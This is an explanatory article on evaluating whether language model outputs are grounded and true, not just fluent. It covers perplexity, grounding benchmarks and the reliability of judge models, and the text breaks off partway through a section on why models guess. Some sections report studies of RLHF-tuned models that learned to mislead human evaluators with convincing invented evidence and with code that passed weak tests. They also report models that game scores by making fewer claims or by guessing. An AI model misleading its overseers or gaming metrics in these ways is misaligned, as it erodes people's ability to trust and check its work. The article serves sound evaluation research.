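# How to evaluate whether language model outputs are grounded and meaningful, not just fluent

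## What fluency is and why it misleads readers

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use those probabilities to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Their prose is nearly always fluent, which means natural and well formed. In human writing, fluency is a fair sign of knowledge, because someone who can write a clean page on kidney disease has usually learned something about kidneys. It is a much weaker sign in a language model's writing, which can be equally fluent whether it is true or false and whether it rests on a good source or none. People who evaluate these systems therefore test for fluency, truth and grounding in sources separately.

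### Producing text one token at a time

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. A language model takes the tokens so far (the prefix) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), a set of course slides, writes this probability as $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. To generate text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. Picking the most probable token every time is called greedy decoding. Chatbots more often pick at random, in a way that favors more probable tokens. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

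Developers first train a language model on a very large body of human writing, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. This trains the model to predict text, without checking whether statements are true. True statements still often end up more probable than false ones because people write down many true things.

A later stage of training uses human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the ratings. They then adjust the language model until its outputs earn a high reward. This training optimizes only for the reward model's score, which can differ both from what raters with limited time approve and from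 what the developers want, such as correct answers. If raters favor confident prose, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the language model.

### Why a typical text need not be a true one

The standard measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right).$$

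If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of one half, the passage's perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were picking at random from ten tokens each time. The lowest possible value is 1. Researchers compute perplexity on human writing to compare models, and on a model's own output as a rough score for fluency. A low value means that the text resembles the patterns the model learned in training, so a mistake repeated on thousands of web pages can easily have a lower perplexity than a correction that appears on only a few.

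Typicality and truth do overlap. One way to measure the overlap is to give a model several completions of a passage, only one of them true, and count how often the true one has the lowest perplexity. *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) reports that models not yet tuned for a particular task typically picked the true completion 60–70% of the time. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023), which introduced this test under the name FACTOR, found that models with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text generally scored better on it. But the model with lower perplexity was sometimes less accurate. GPT-J-6B had a perplexity of 7.4 and a factual accuracy of 53.5%, while OPT-66B, a much larger model, had a perplexity of 7.6 and an accuracy of 57.7%.

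A single passage's fluency can be unrelated to its factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that adds noise to protect the people whose records are in the training data. The privacy-protected models often wrote text with lower average perplexity, but the ordinary model scored higher on FActScore, which measures the share of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. Across all the generated texts, perplexity did not predict FActScore.

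*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem is mathematical. Its proof concerns a toy task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose that the model copies a string of zeros correctly at any length, with complete confidence. In the common transformer designs that the proof covers, changing one symbol in a very long input hardly changes the output probabilities. So when the input is all zeros except for a final 1, the model writes zeros to the end and gets the last symbol wrong. Perplexity averages the penalty for that one symbol over all $N$ positions, so as the string grows, the average shrinks towards zero and the wrong copy gets a nearly perfect score. The same pattern appeared, with some noise, in tests on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Copying bits is an artificial task, but many factual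 errors affect perplexity in a similar way. A single wrong date in a long and otherwise correct paragraph barely changes the average.

Averaging is not the only culprit. Take a yes-or-no task in which a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$, and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. The logarithm of its perplexity is then

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c).$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with confidence $c=0.6$ has a log-perplexity of 0.63. A model that is right 80% of the time with $c=0.99$ scores 0.93, which is worse, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Anyone choosing between them by perplexity would reject the more accurate model. Veličković and colleagues calculate how much accuracy must increase with a given rise in confidence before perplexity improves.

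### Form, support, truth and sense

Linguists test whether a sentence is well formed by asking speakers of the language whether it is acceptable. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." English speakers recognise this as a well-formed sentence but reject the same words in reverse order, although neither string makes sense. Chomsky assumed that neither had ever occurred in English, and concluded that being grammatical is different from being meaningful or being probable. Evaluators have since automated the acceptability judgement. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) measures fluency with a classifier trained on acceptability labels, and a classifier that had learned those labels perfectly would have to accept Chomsky's meaningless sentence.

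Good form is one of several properties a reply can have, and an invented example shows how a reply can have some without the others. A town library posts a notice: "Closed from 3 March for roof repairs. Reopening 10 May." The second date is a misprint for 10 June. The repairs cost £40,000, which the notice does not mention. Somebody asks a chatbot to summarise the notice and gets one of these replies.

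| Reply | Test it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Library it close since 3 March, for repairing of roof." | Fluent | The grammar is broken, though the content is right. |
| "The library closed on 3 March for roof repairs costing £40,000." | Grounded | The cost is correct, but nothing in the notice supports it. |
| "The library closed on 3 March for roof repairs and reopens on 10 May." | Factual | The reply matches the notice, and the notice is wrong. |
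| "The library closed on 3 March for roof repairs, and its Tuesdays lean quietly uphill." | Meaningful | No one could tell what would make the last clause true. |

Each reply passes the other three tests. The last reply counts as grounded and factual because it is nonsense, so it makes no claim that could lack a source's support or be false. "Meaningful" here means only that a competent reader can work out what the words assert. Whether a model's words refer to anything is a harder question. "Hallucination", the usual name for a plausible claim without support, can mean failing either the grounded or the factual test, since some studies define it by whether a source supports the claim and others by whether the claim is true.

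The tests also differ in how much effort they take. A reader spots the broken grammar at a glance and the uphill Tuesdays a moment later. Someone has to open the notice and compare it with the output to catch the £40,000. That comparison won't reveal the wrong date, so someone has to ring the library. Busy readers do the quickest check and tend to let it stand in for the slower ones.

Evaluators can try to prevent this by scoring fluency separately from everything else. They often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs one such judge to ignore "false, implausible, or unsupported claims" when it rates fluency. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) advises scoring readability, relevance, faithfulness to content, and support independently.

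Separate scores raise the problem of how to combine them, and here a little standard vocabulary helps.

- Precision is the share of what a rater or system picks out that it was right to pick out; for the claims in a text, it is the share of stated claims that have support.
- Recall is the share of what it should have picked out that it did; for a text, it is the share of the relevant facts that the text states, also called coverage.
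- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low if either one is low.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean to combine three scores from a judge model, each from 0 to 4, for expressing a requested trait, following the instruction and fluency. A reply that scores 1 for the trait and 4 for the other two has an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2, so fluency can only partly make up for a failure elsewhere.

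### What human raters notice

People who read a text and give it one overall verdict have no such protection. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary readers could tell human writing from the output of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI models released in 2019 and 2020. The 780 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read five stories, five local news articles or five recipes and rated each passage on a four-point scale from definitely human-written to definitely machine-generated. They judged correctly whether a person or a machine wrote a passage 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, no better than guessing. On news, they caught only 37% of GPT-3's articles, and only 54% of the articles they labelled machine-generated were by GPT-3. About half of all ratings were still "definitely"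 human or "definitely" machine.

The reasons readers gave for their judgements are more troubling than their failure to recognise machine-written text. Clark and colleagues coded 150 of the readers' comments and found that 47% of the labels concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, while 25% concerned content. Readers also cited the same features for opposite verdicts, taking spelling errors in one case as proof that a human wrote the passage and in another as proof that a machine did. Clark and colleagues did not examine whether the passages were true.

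Training helped a little. A new group of readers, told in advance that grammar and style could mislead them and that repetition and factual errors were better clues, reached 52% accuracy. Another group practised on three examples with explanations and reached 55%. The share of that group's comments that were about content doubled to 50%, so practice changed what people looked at, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy in any one of the three kinds of text. The exact percentages apply to the old models tested. Later models write better, so there is little reason to think untrained readers have caught up.

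Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, went on to ask whether style changes how many errors people see. They gave five chatbot models of the time three sorts of request: summarise a news article, write a product description, answer a how-to question. A hidden instruction told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or else cautiously and uncertainly. Other versions asked for simple or for technical language, and a baseline had no instruction about style. Crowdworkers who could not see the instruction marked the answers for errors of several kinds, with written guidance to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves, more carefully, to estimate the real error rates. The results for factual errors, leaving out answers that refused the request, were these:

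| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found roughly twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found about two thirds fewer. Some of the rise in real errors occurred because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, but this doesn't explain why the crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive answers. Technical language did not have the same effect, since the crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in technical prose as in simple prose.

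The sizes of these effects should be treated with care. The 300 answers cover five styles, about 60 each, so the 24.6% represents about fifteen faulty texts. The researchers who did the careful checking also held the hypothesis. The direction is easier to trust because inconsistencies with the request show the same widening gap.

In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues studied what goes into a single overall score. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and another group marked the same outputs for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request lowered it much less. The experiment also deliberately included some answers that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as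 less factual, even though pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't change whether its claims are true. A bad general impression had affected what was supposed to be a separate judgement. Presumably a good impression can do the same, and assertive answers tended to make a good impression. Across the answers in the style experiment, rated assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

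### From raters to training

RLHF trains a reward model to imitate ratings like these, and the reward model can exaggerate the raters' biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models preferred vague answers and jargon more than people did. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), several judge models acting as peer reviewers also preferred papers rewritten in confident, native-sounding English.

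Wen and colleagues reported that training on approval produces systems that are better at seeming right than at being right. They tuned one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. They ran the question-answering training twice, with a different reward model each time. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged outputs from before and after tuning, without knowing which was which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The judges earned bonuses for correct judgements.

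Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two question-answering runs and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. On items that the models got wrong both before and after tuning, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in question answering, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The untuned model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The tuned model's programs were harder to read, and even when faulty they tended to pass the few simple tests that the judges wrote.

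*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and other researchers cited it as evidence that ordinary training produces misleading systems. That interpretation is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model in the question-answering task never saw the passage the questions were about, so it could reward an argument for little besides sounding right. This gave the model being trained a reason to argue well rather than read carefully. That model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, though the passages average about 5,000, and the critics estimate that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left. When they reran this training, the model learned to give the same letter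 as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two question-answering set-ups. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, chance level, to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. With the newer model but the old truncation, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. The programming task has a milder version of this fault, since the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

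The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from the original team. They defend the truncation as common practice among developers with modest computing budgets. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long document. The second point has some merit, because such raters exist and developers do train on their ratings. But the paper did not mention either choice, and its claim was about standard practice. The result better supports the narrower claim that training on approval rewards persuasion when the rater cannot check the answer.

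The results from human readers still hold. Experienced readers accepted well over half of the tuned model's wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them and money at stake. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study with their repaired model, so we don't know whether a properly built training run would have the same effect on readers.

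## Checking whether claims are supported by a source

Many readers in those experiments judged a text by its style. Evaluators can instead compare each of its claims with a source. A text is grounded in a source if the source supports every claim that needs support. Greetings, questions and opinions don't need support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023), by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, tests a claim by putting "According to this source" in front of it and asking whether a reader who has the source would agree.

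The test doesn't check whether the source is right, so the library summary that repeated the misprinted reopening date of 10 May passes, while a chatbot that gave the correct date, 10 June, would fail. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept this consequence in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. Their benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) gives a model a document and a request, and the answer must follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model learned elsewhere. Users often want this. Someone who asks about the notice periods in a contract needs to know what is in the contract, including any mistakes.

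A claim can fail by contradicting the source or by lacking support in it, and some evaluators record which. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference in one of their instructions for judge models, using a source that states that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Bananas are green" contradicts this source, while "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported but may well be true.

### From a text to a score

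The usual procedure has four steps. First, an evaluator, now almost always a language model, splits the text into atomic claims, each a single piece of information that can be checked on its own. "The library closed on 3 March for roof repairs costing £40,000" contains three: the library closed on 3 March, the closure was for roof repairs, and the repairs cost £40,000. Each claim has to make sense in isolation, so the evaluator must replace "they" in "They cost £40,000" with "the repairs". How finely the evaluator splits the text affects the result. If a source supports two of the three claims above, it would support only one of two if the evaluator had kept the date and the reason together.

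The second step is to find evidence. The evaluator uses the document the user supplied or, if there isn't one, follows the text's citations or searches the web. The third step is to decide whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the evidence has to accept the claim too. The claim can be worded differently from the evidence. The library notice entails "The library is shut in April", even though the word "April" does not appear in it. It does not entail "The library is shut in April because the roof leaked", because the notice does not support the part about the roof. A strict evaluator marks that whole statement unsupported unless the splitting step has separated its two halves.

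The last step is to combine the verdicts on individual claims into a score. One option is precision, the share of claims that are supported. FACTS Grounding is stricter and counts a whole answer as inaccurate if any claim in it is ungrounded. The two methods can give very different results for long answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims has only a 60% chance of passing the stricter test, and one with twenty claims has a 36% chance.

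FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this procedure for long texts by checking generated biographies against Wikipedia. A year later, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) replaced the fixed reference with Google Search. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

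SAFE checks claims against only the snippets on the search results page, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD*. Snippets are usually enough for facts that would appear in the opening lines of an encyclopedia article, but they work badly when the support is in a table or on page 40. In one of their examples, SAFE rejected the claim that a physics review discusses how leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, could affect a certain rare decay. The snippets described only a general review, although the review does discuss the decay later in the text.

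### HalluHard and the judge that opens the source

Fan and colleagues built a judge that reads the sources themselves. It extracts claims that come with a citation and runs up to five rounds of search on each, stopping once the evidence seems sufficient. In each round it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. A separate model then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most, and the judge makes two checks. The reference check passes if the cited work exists and the details given for it are correct. The content check passes if the work supports what the text says about it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

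One example is a statement about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions described in a real paper. The statement cites the paper correctly but says that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", while the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper exists would miss this error.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on content 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so the judge is close to the best one could expect. I would not read much into the order of the automatic judges, though, since three percentage points is about four claims.

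Most of the disagreements were about how strict to be. One claim cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping students who struggle, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected it because the questions are not in the book, while the OpenAI model and the students accepted it as a fair application of her ideas. The students also disagreed with each other, mainly over how closely a claim has to follow the source's wording. A better judge would not remove this disagreement, because someone still has to choose the standard.

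HalluHard, the benchmark that uses this judge, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model being tested must cite sources in its answers. Another language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user. In the first three fields, the judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer. Code rarely includes citations, so for programming questions the judge checks the whole answer for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist.

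Across the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode averaged 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. For the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below is calculated from their figures by subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims and dividing by the number of claims whose reference was sound.

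| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Content fails although the reference is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures for both models. It removed 65% of the content failures for Opus but only 30% for GPT-5.2. In percentage points, Opus's content failures fell more than its reference failures (54 points against 32), but they started from a much higher level. The first two columns overlap, since a nonexistent paper can't support the claim that cites it. The last column avoids this overlap and is closer to what a reader would experience. With search on, nearly every reference leads to a real work, but that work doesn't support the claim for a quarter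 of Opus's claims and half of GPT-5.2's.

Claude may owe some of its lead to citing sources it could open. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited encyclopedias more often.

These percentages depend heavily on the questions. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. On LongFact, the older question set SAFE was designed for, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing, because the web covers those topics thoroughly. Fan and colleagues tested only models released in the second half of 2025. Newer models may well do better, since the more capable model in a family usually had the lower rate.

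Results got worse in longer conversations in every field except programming. Models repeated between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer in later answers. A reader who sees the same citation three times might take the repetition as confirmation.

### Scoring well by saying little

An answer can score high on precision by making few claims. Suppose a source contains twenty facts relevant to a question. One answer makes ten claims, of which the source supports eight, each stating a different relevant fact. Its precision is 8/10 = 0.8 and its coverage is 8/20 = 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.53. A second answer makes only two claims, both supported. Its precision is 1.0, its coverage is 0.1, and its F1 is 0.18. The second answer ranks higher on precision even though it leaves out eighteen of the twenty facts.

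HalluHard has this loophole too. Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per answer reduces the problem. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but an answer with only five safe claims would still get a perfect score.

Measuring coverage requires a list of the relevant facts, and for most questions nobody has one. The SAFE researchers chose a target number of facts and gave credit for supported claims up to that number. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) instead uses Formula 1 racing, where a program can write the list from timing data. These data record when each driver stopped for tyres, which tyres went on, and where everyone finished. Models received the data for one strategic decision and had to explain that decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program checked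 them against the data.

Scoring coverage as well as precision changed the ranking of the six general-purpose models in all three languages. In Spanish and Portuguese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision but the highest F1, because it wrote more and covered over 80% of the facts. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, at 0.887, but it covered only 46% of the facts and had the lowest F1, at 0.608, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.617. The paper's abstract presents Grok's fall as the main result but omits that it happened only in Portuguese. In English, Grok had the highest F1 of the six.

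To test whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them, Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that poor prompting doesn't explain the omissions. But it would be odd for a request for more facts to lower coverage this much, and Santillana mentions a scoring fault that could have done so. When the model that extracted claims hit usage limits, failed extractions could silently count as zero, which reversed one ranking until Santillana reran the scoring. Santillana doesn't report that this happened in the prompting test, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

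The paper has one author, and no human judges have yet checked its scores. The program can also check only the types of fact it has been given, so one explanation received a perfect precision score even though it named a driver's teammate as Verstappen and mentioned a title fight, neither of which was in the data. These limits do not affect the basic point about precision, which follows from arithmetic. In a second test, with weather forecasts, the most precise model was again not the most complete, though the effect was smaller because a forecast contains fewer facts to omit.

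FACTS Grounding closes the loophole more crudely. Its judge models also check whether an answer addresses the request, and an answer that doesn't counts as inaccurate even if it is fully grounded. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The annual report supports this answer, but the answer doesn't explain the fall. In the first version of the benchmark, an answer was disqualified only if all three judges rated it evasive. This rule lowered scores by between 1% and 5% and swapped the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8 to 82.9, behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 83.6.

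This rule sets a minimum and does not measure coverage. An answer that gives two of the five reasons for the fall in revenue would probably pass. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion test with questions about images that measures both coverage and contradictions, using human-written lists of essential facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 scored 59.9% and 64.7%, so which model ranks higher depends on which of the two is measured.

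### How often the judges are wrong

All of these scores rely on a judge model's verdicts, except where a program can do the checking. Jacovi and colleagues found that these verdicts depend heavily on the judge's instructions. They tried seven versions of the instructions with GPT-4o on answers that people had already labelled. Depending on the version, GPT-4o accepted between 18% and 98% of the ungrounded answers. The version that accepted the fewest also rejected 39% of the grounded ones.

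For the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using two partly because judge models tend to favour their own outputs. They tested candidate judges on 320 labelled answers and selected by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for spotting grounded and ungrounded answers. The published percentages imply that 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 were not, so we can recover the counts behind those percentages. The last row shows an imaginary judge, added for comparison.

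| Judge | Grounded answers passed, of 252 | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| Passes everything | 252 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1 |

The imaginary judge, which calls every answer grounded without reading it, has the best accuracy of the three. When about four in five answers are grounded, a judge that always says yes is right about four times in five, so we learn very little from an accuracy of 72% or 76%. Macro-F1 reveals the problem because it averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, and the imaginary judge scores zero on the ungrounded ones.

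On that half, the real judges reach an F1 of only 46 and 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash misses more than half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 catches two thirds of them but also flags 69 grounded answers. Most of the answers that each judge flags are actually grounded. Neither would be much use for telling a user which answers to distrust.

A leaderboard needs less than this because it only compares averages, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The errors also shrink the differences between models' scores. If the two judges made errors at these same rates for every model, a model whose answers were always grounded would average 78, and one whose answers never were would average 42. A real difference of ten points between two models would appear as fewer than four. The error rates must vary somewhat between models, because a few score below 42, although disqualified answers may account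 for some of that. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the grounding test with 74.2, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9 and GPT-5 with 69.6. Given the judges' errors, the top score does not show that a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contain unsupported claims.

Evaluators can avoid using judge models by inventing the world that the claims describe. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) asks models about small game worlds laid out on a grid, chess positions, and records of work on a Linux computer. For the games, a program derives the right answers from the complete state of the world. For the Linux records, a language model wrote the questions and answers from logged changes to the files. Answers in all three are marked using fixed rules. HalluWorld counts a claim as a hallucination if it is false in the relevant world, so it tests truth, using that world in place of a source.

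GPT-5.5 in its reasoning mode was wrong on 5.0% of the grid questions. Its error rate was 0.4% when it had to report what was in front of it and 25.3% when it had to work out what an action would cause. Written information could also increase errors. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time, and 42.0% of the time when the level included a notice board with accurate rules.

This certainty requires short answers in a fixed form, unlike a page of prose. HalluWorld also defines hallucination more broadly than HalluHard does. It counts a wrong prediction about a chess move, whereas Fan and colleagues, in HalluHard, treat a faulty calculation as a reasoning error and exclude it. The hallucination rates from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

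### Citing the right passage, and using it

A citation to a forty-page report is hard to check unless it identifies where the supporting evidence is. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can locate that evidence. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents that average 40.6 pages. A model must answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer.

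Ma and colleagues identified which passages matter by having a strong model answer each question with one piece of evidence hidden at a time. If hiding a piece made the answer wrong, they labelled that piece crucial. They threw out questions that a model could answer without any document. Their main measure, strict attributed accuracy, gives credit only when the answer and the cited evidence are both good enough.

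Many models gave good answers but cited the wrong place. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers and had a strict score of 59.0. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 and 17.5. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 86.1 and 76.0. The answer score is an average of marks out of five, while the strict score is a share of questions, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how many good answers had bad citations.

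Ma and colleagues take these gaps as a sign that the models' answers are poorly grounded. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, suspected instead that the models had trouble writing coordinates. They had six open models answer 719 of the questions and quote their evidence word for word, while separate software located the quotations on the page. The models found 25.9–46.9% of the necessary evidence this way, compared with at most 8.1% when they wrote coordinates, and their answers were about as good as before. The share of correct answers without adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%.

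So the test's format caused a good part of these models' failure, but in every model at least 39% of the correct answers still lacked adequate evidence. The experiment doesn't cover closed models such as GPT-5.4, so we don't know how much of their gap has the same cause.

A model may cite a passage that supports its answer without having used that passage to produce the answer. Suppose a chatbot learned from a news story in its training data that the town library would close on 3 March. When a user asks about the library, the chatbot writes that date, then searches for a page to cite and finds a notice of the closure. Every judge in this section would pass the claim because the notice supports it, even though the chatbot did not get the date from the notice. Fan and colleagues treat a quotation they can verify as evidence that the model is drawing on the document. That inference is weak when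 the model can search the web, because it can look for a quotation to fit a claim it has already made.

Finding out what an answer relied on takes an experiment. One could change the date in the notice to 4 March and ask again. If the chatbot still says 3 March and still cites the notice, the date came from somewhere else. Ma and colleagues did this kind of experiment by hiding one passage at a time, but they used it to build the benchmark, not on the models they were grading. A reader who only wants to confirm the closing date doesn't need the experiment, because they can check the date against the notice wherever the chatbot got it. The experiment matters more to a library that plans to correct its notice and expects the chatbot's answers to change.

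## Scoring answers from memory and admissions of ignorance

When no document comes with a question, an evaluator has to know the right answer beforehand. Evaluators usually ask short questions with a single correct answer that won't change. The best-known set is SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. A judge model compares each reply with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. To test memory, evaluators must also switch off web search, because search makes most such questions easy. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scores 95.1% on SimpleQA with search, even though about 3% of the questions are probably faulty.

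FACTS Parametric, by Cheng and colleagues, is a harder set of 2,104 questions. "Parametric" refers to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has retained. One question is who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia contains every answer, so the facts were very probably in the models' training data. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models all got wrong, so the scores are low by design and don't measure how often a model errs in everyday use.

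Two OpenAI models show how the choice of score can affect an evaluation. The row for wrong answers below is 100% minus the other two outcomes.

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Not attempted | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Wrong | 41.1% | 31.0% |
| Correct, as a share of attempted questions | 58.2% | 64.3% |

o3 leads by 1.3 points on plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. That lead is smaller than the margin of error, about two points for each model. In gaining it, o3 also gave wrong answers to an extra 10% of the questions. Plain accuracy doesn't reflect these extra errors because it scores a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance.

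Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite fault. It rewards models for declining to answer, much as precision rewards them for saying less in long answers. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and got 16.0% of all questions right, while GPT-5.1 got 43.2% right. Yet GPT-5 mini scores slightly higher on attempted questions, 49.6% to 48.7%.

Cheng and colleagues also report F1, here the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which puts GPT-5.1 far ahead of GPT-5 mini (45.8 against 24.2). F1 still rewards some guessing. With $c$ correct answers and $m$ attempts on $N$ questions, it equals $2c/(N+m)$. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability $p$ of being right, an average of $2p$ to the numerator, so a guess raises F1 on average whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. GPT-5, with an F1 of 59.7, would improve its expected score by answering any question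 it had more than a 30% chance of getting right.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to this kind of scoring. Its four authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, first explain why a model produces falsehoods after its initial training on human writing, and then why later training fails to remove them.

The first part compares writing with sorting. Take an even mixture of valid statements and random plausible errors, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors:

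$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

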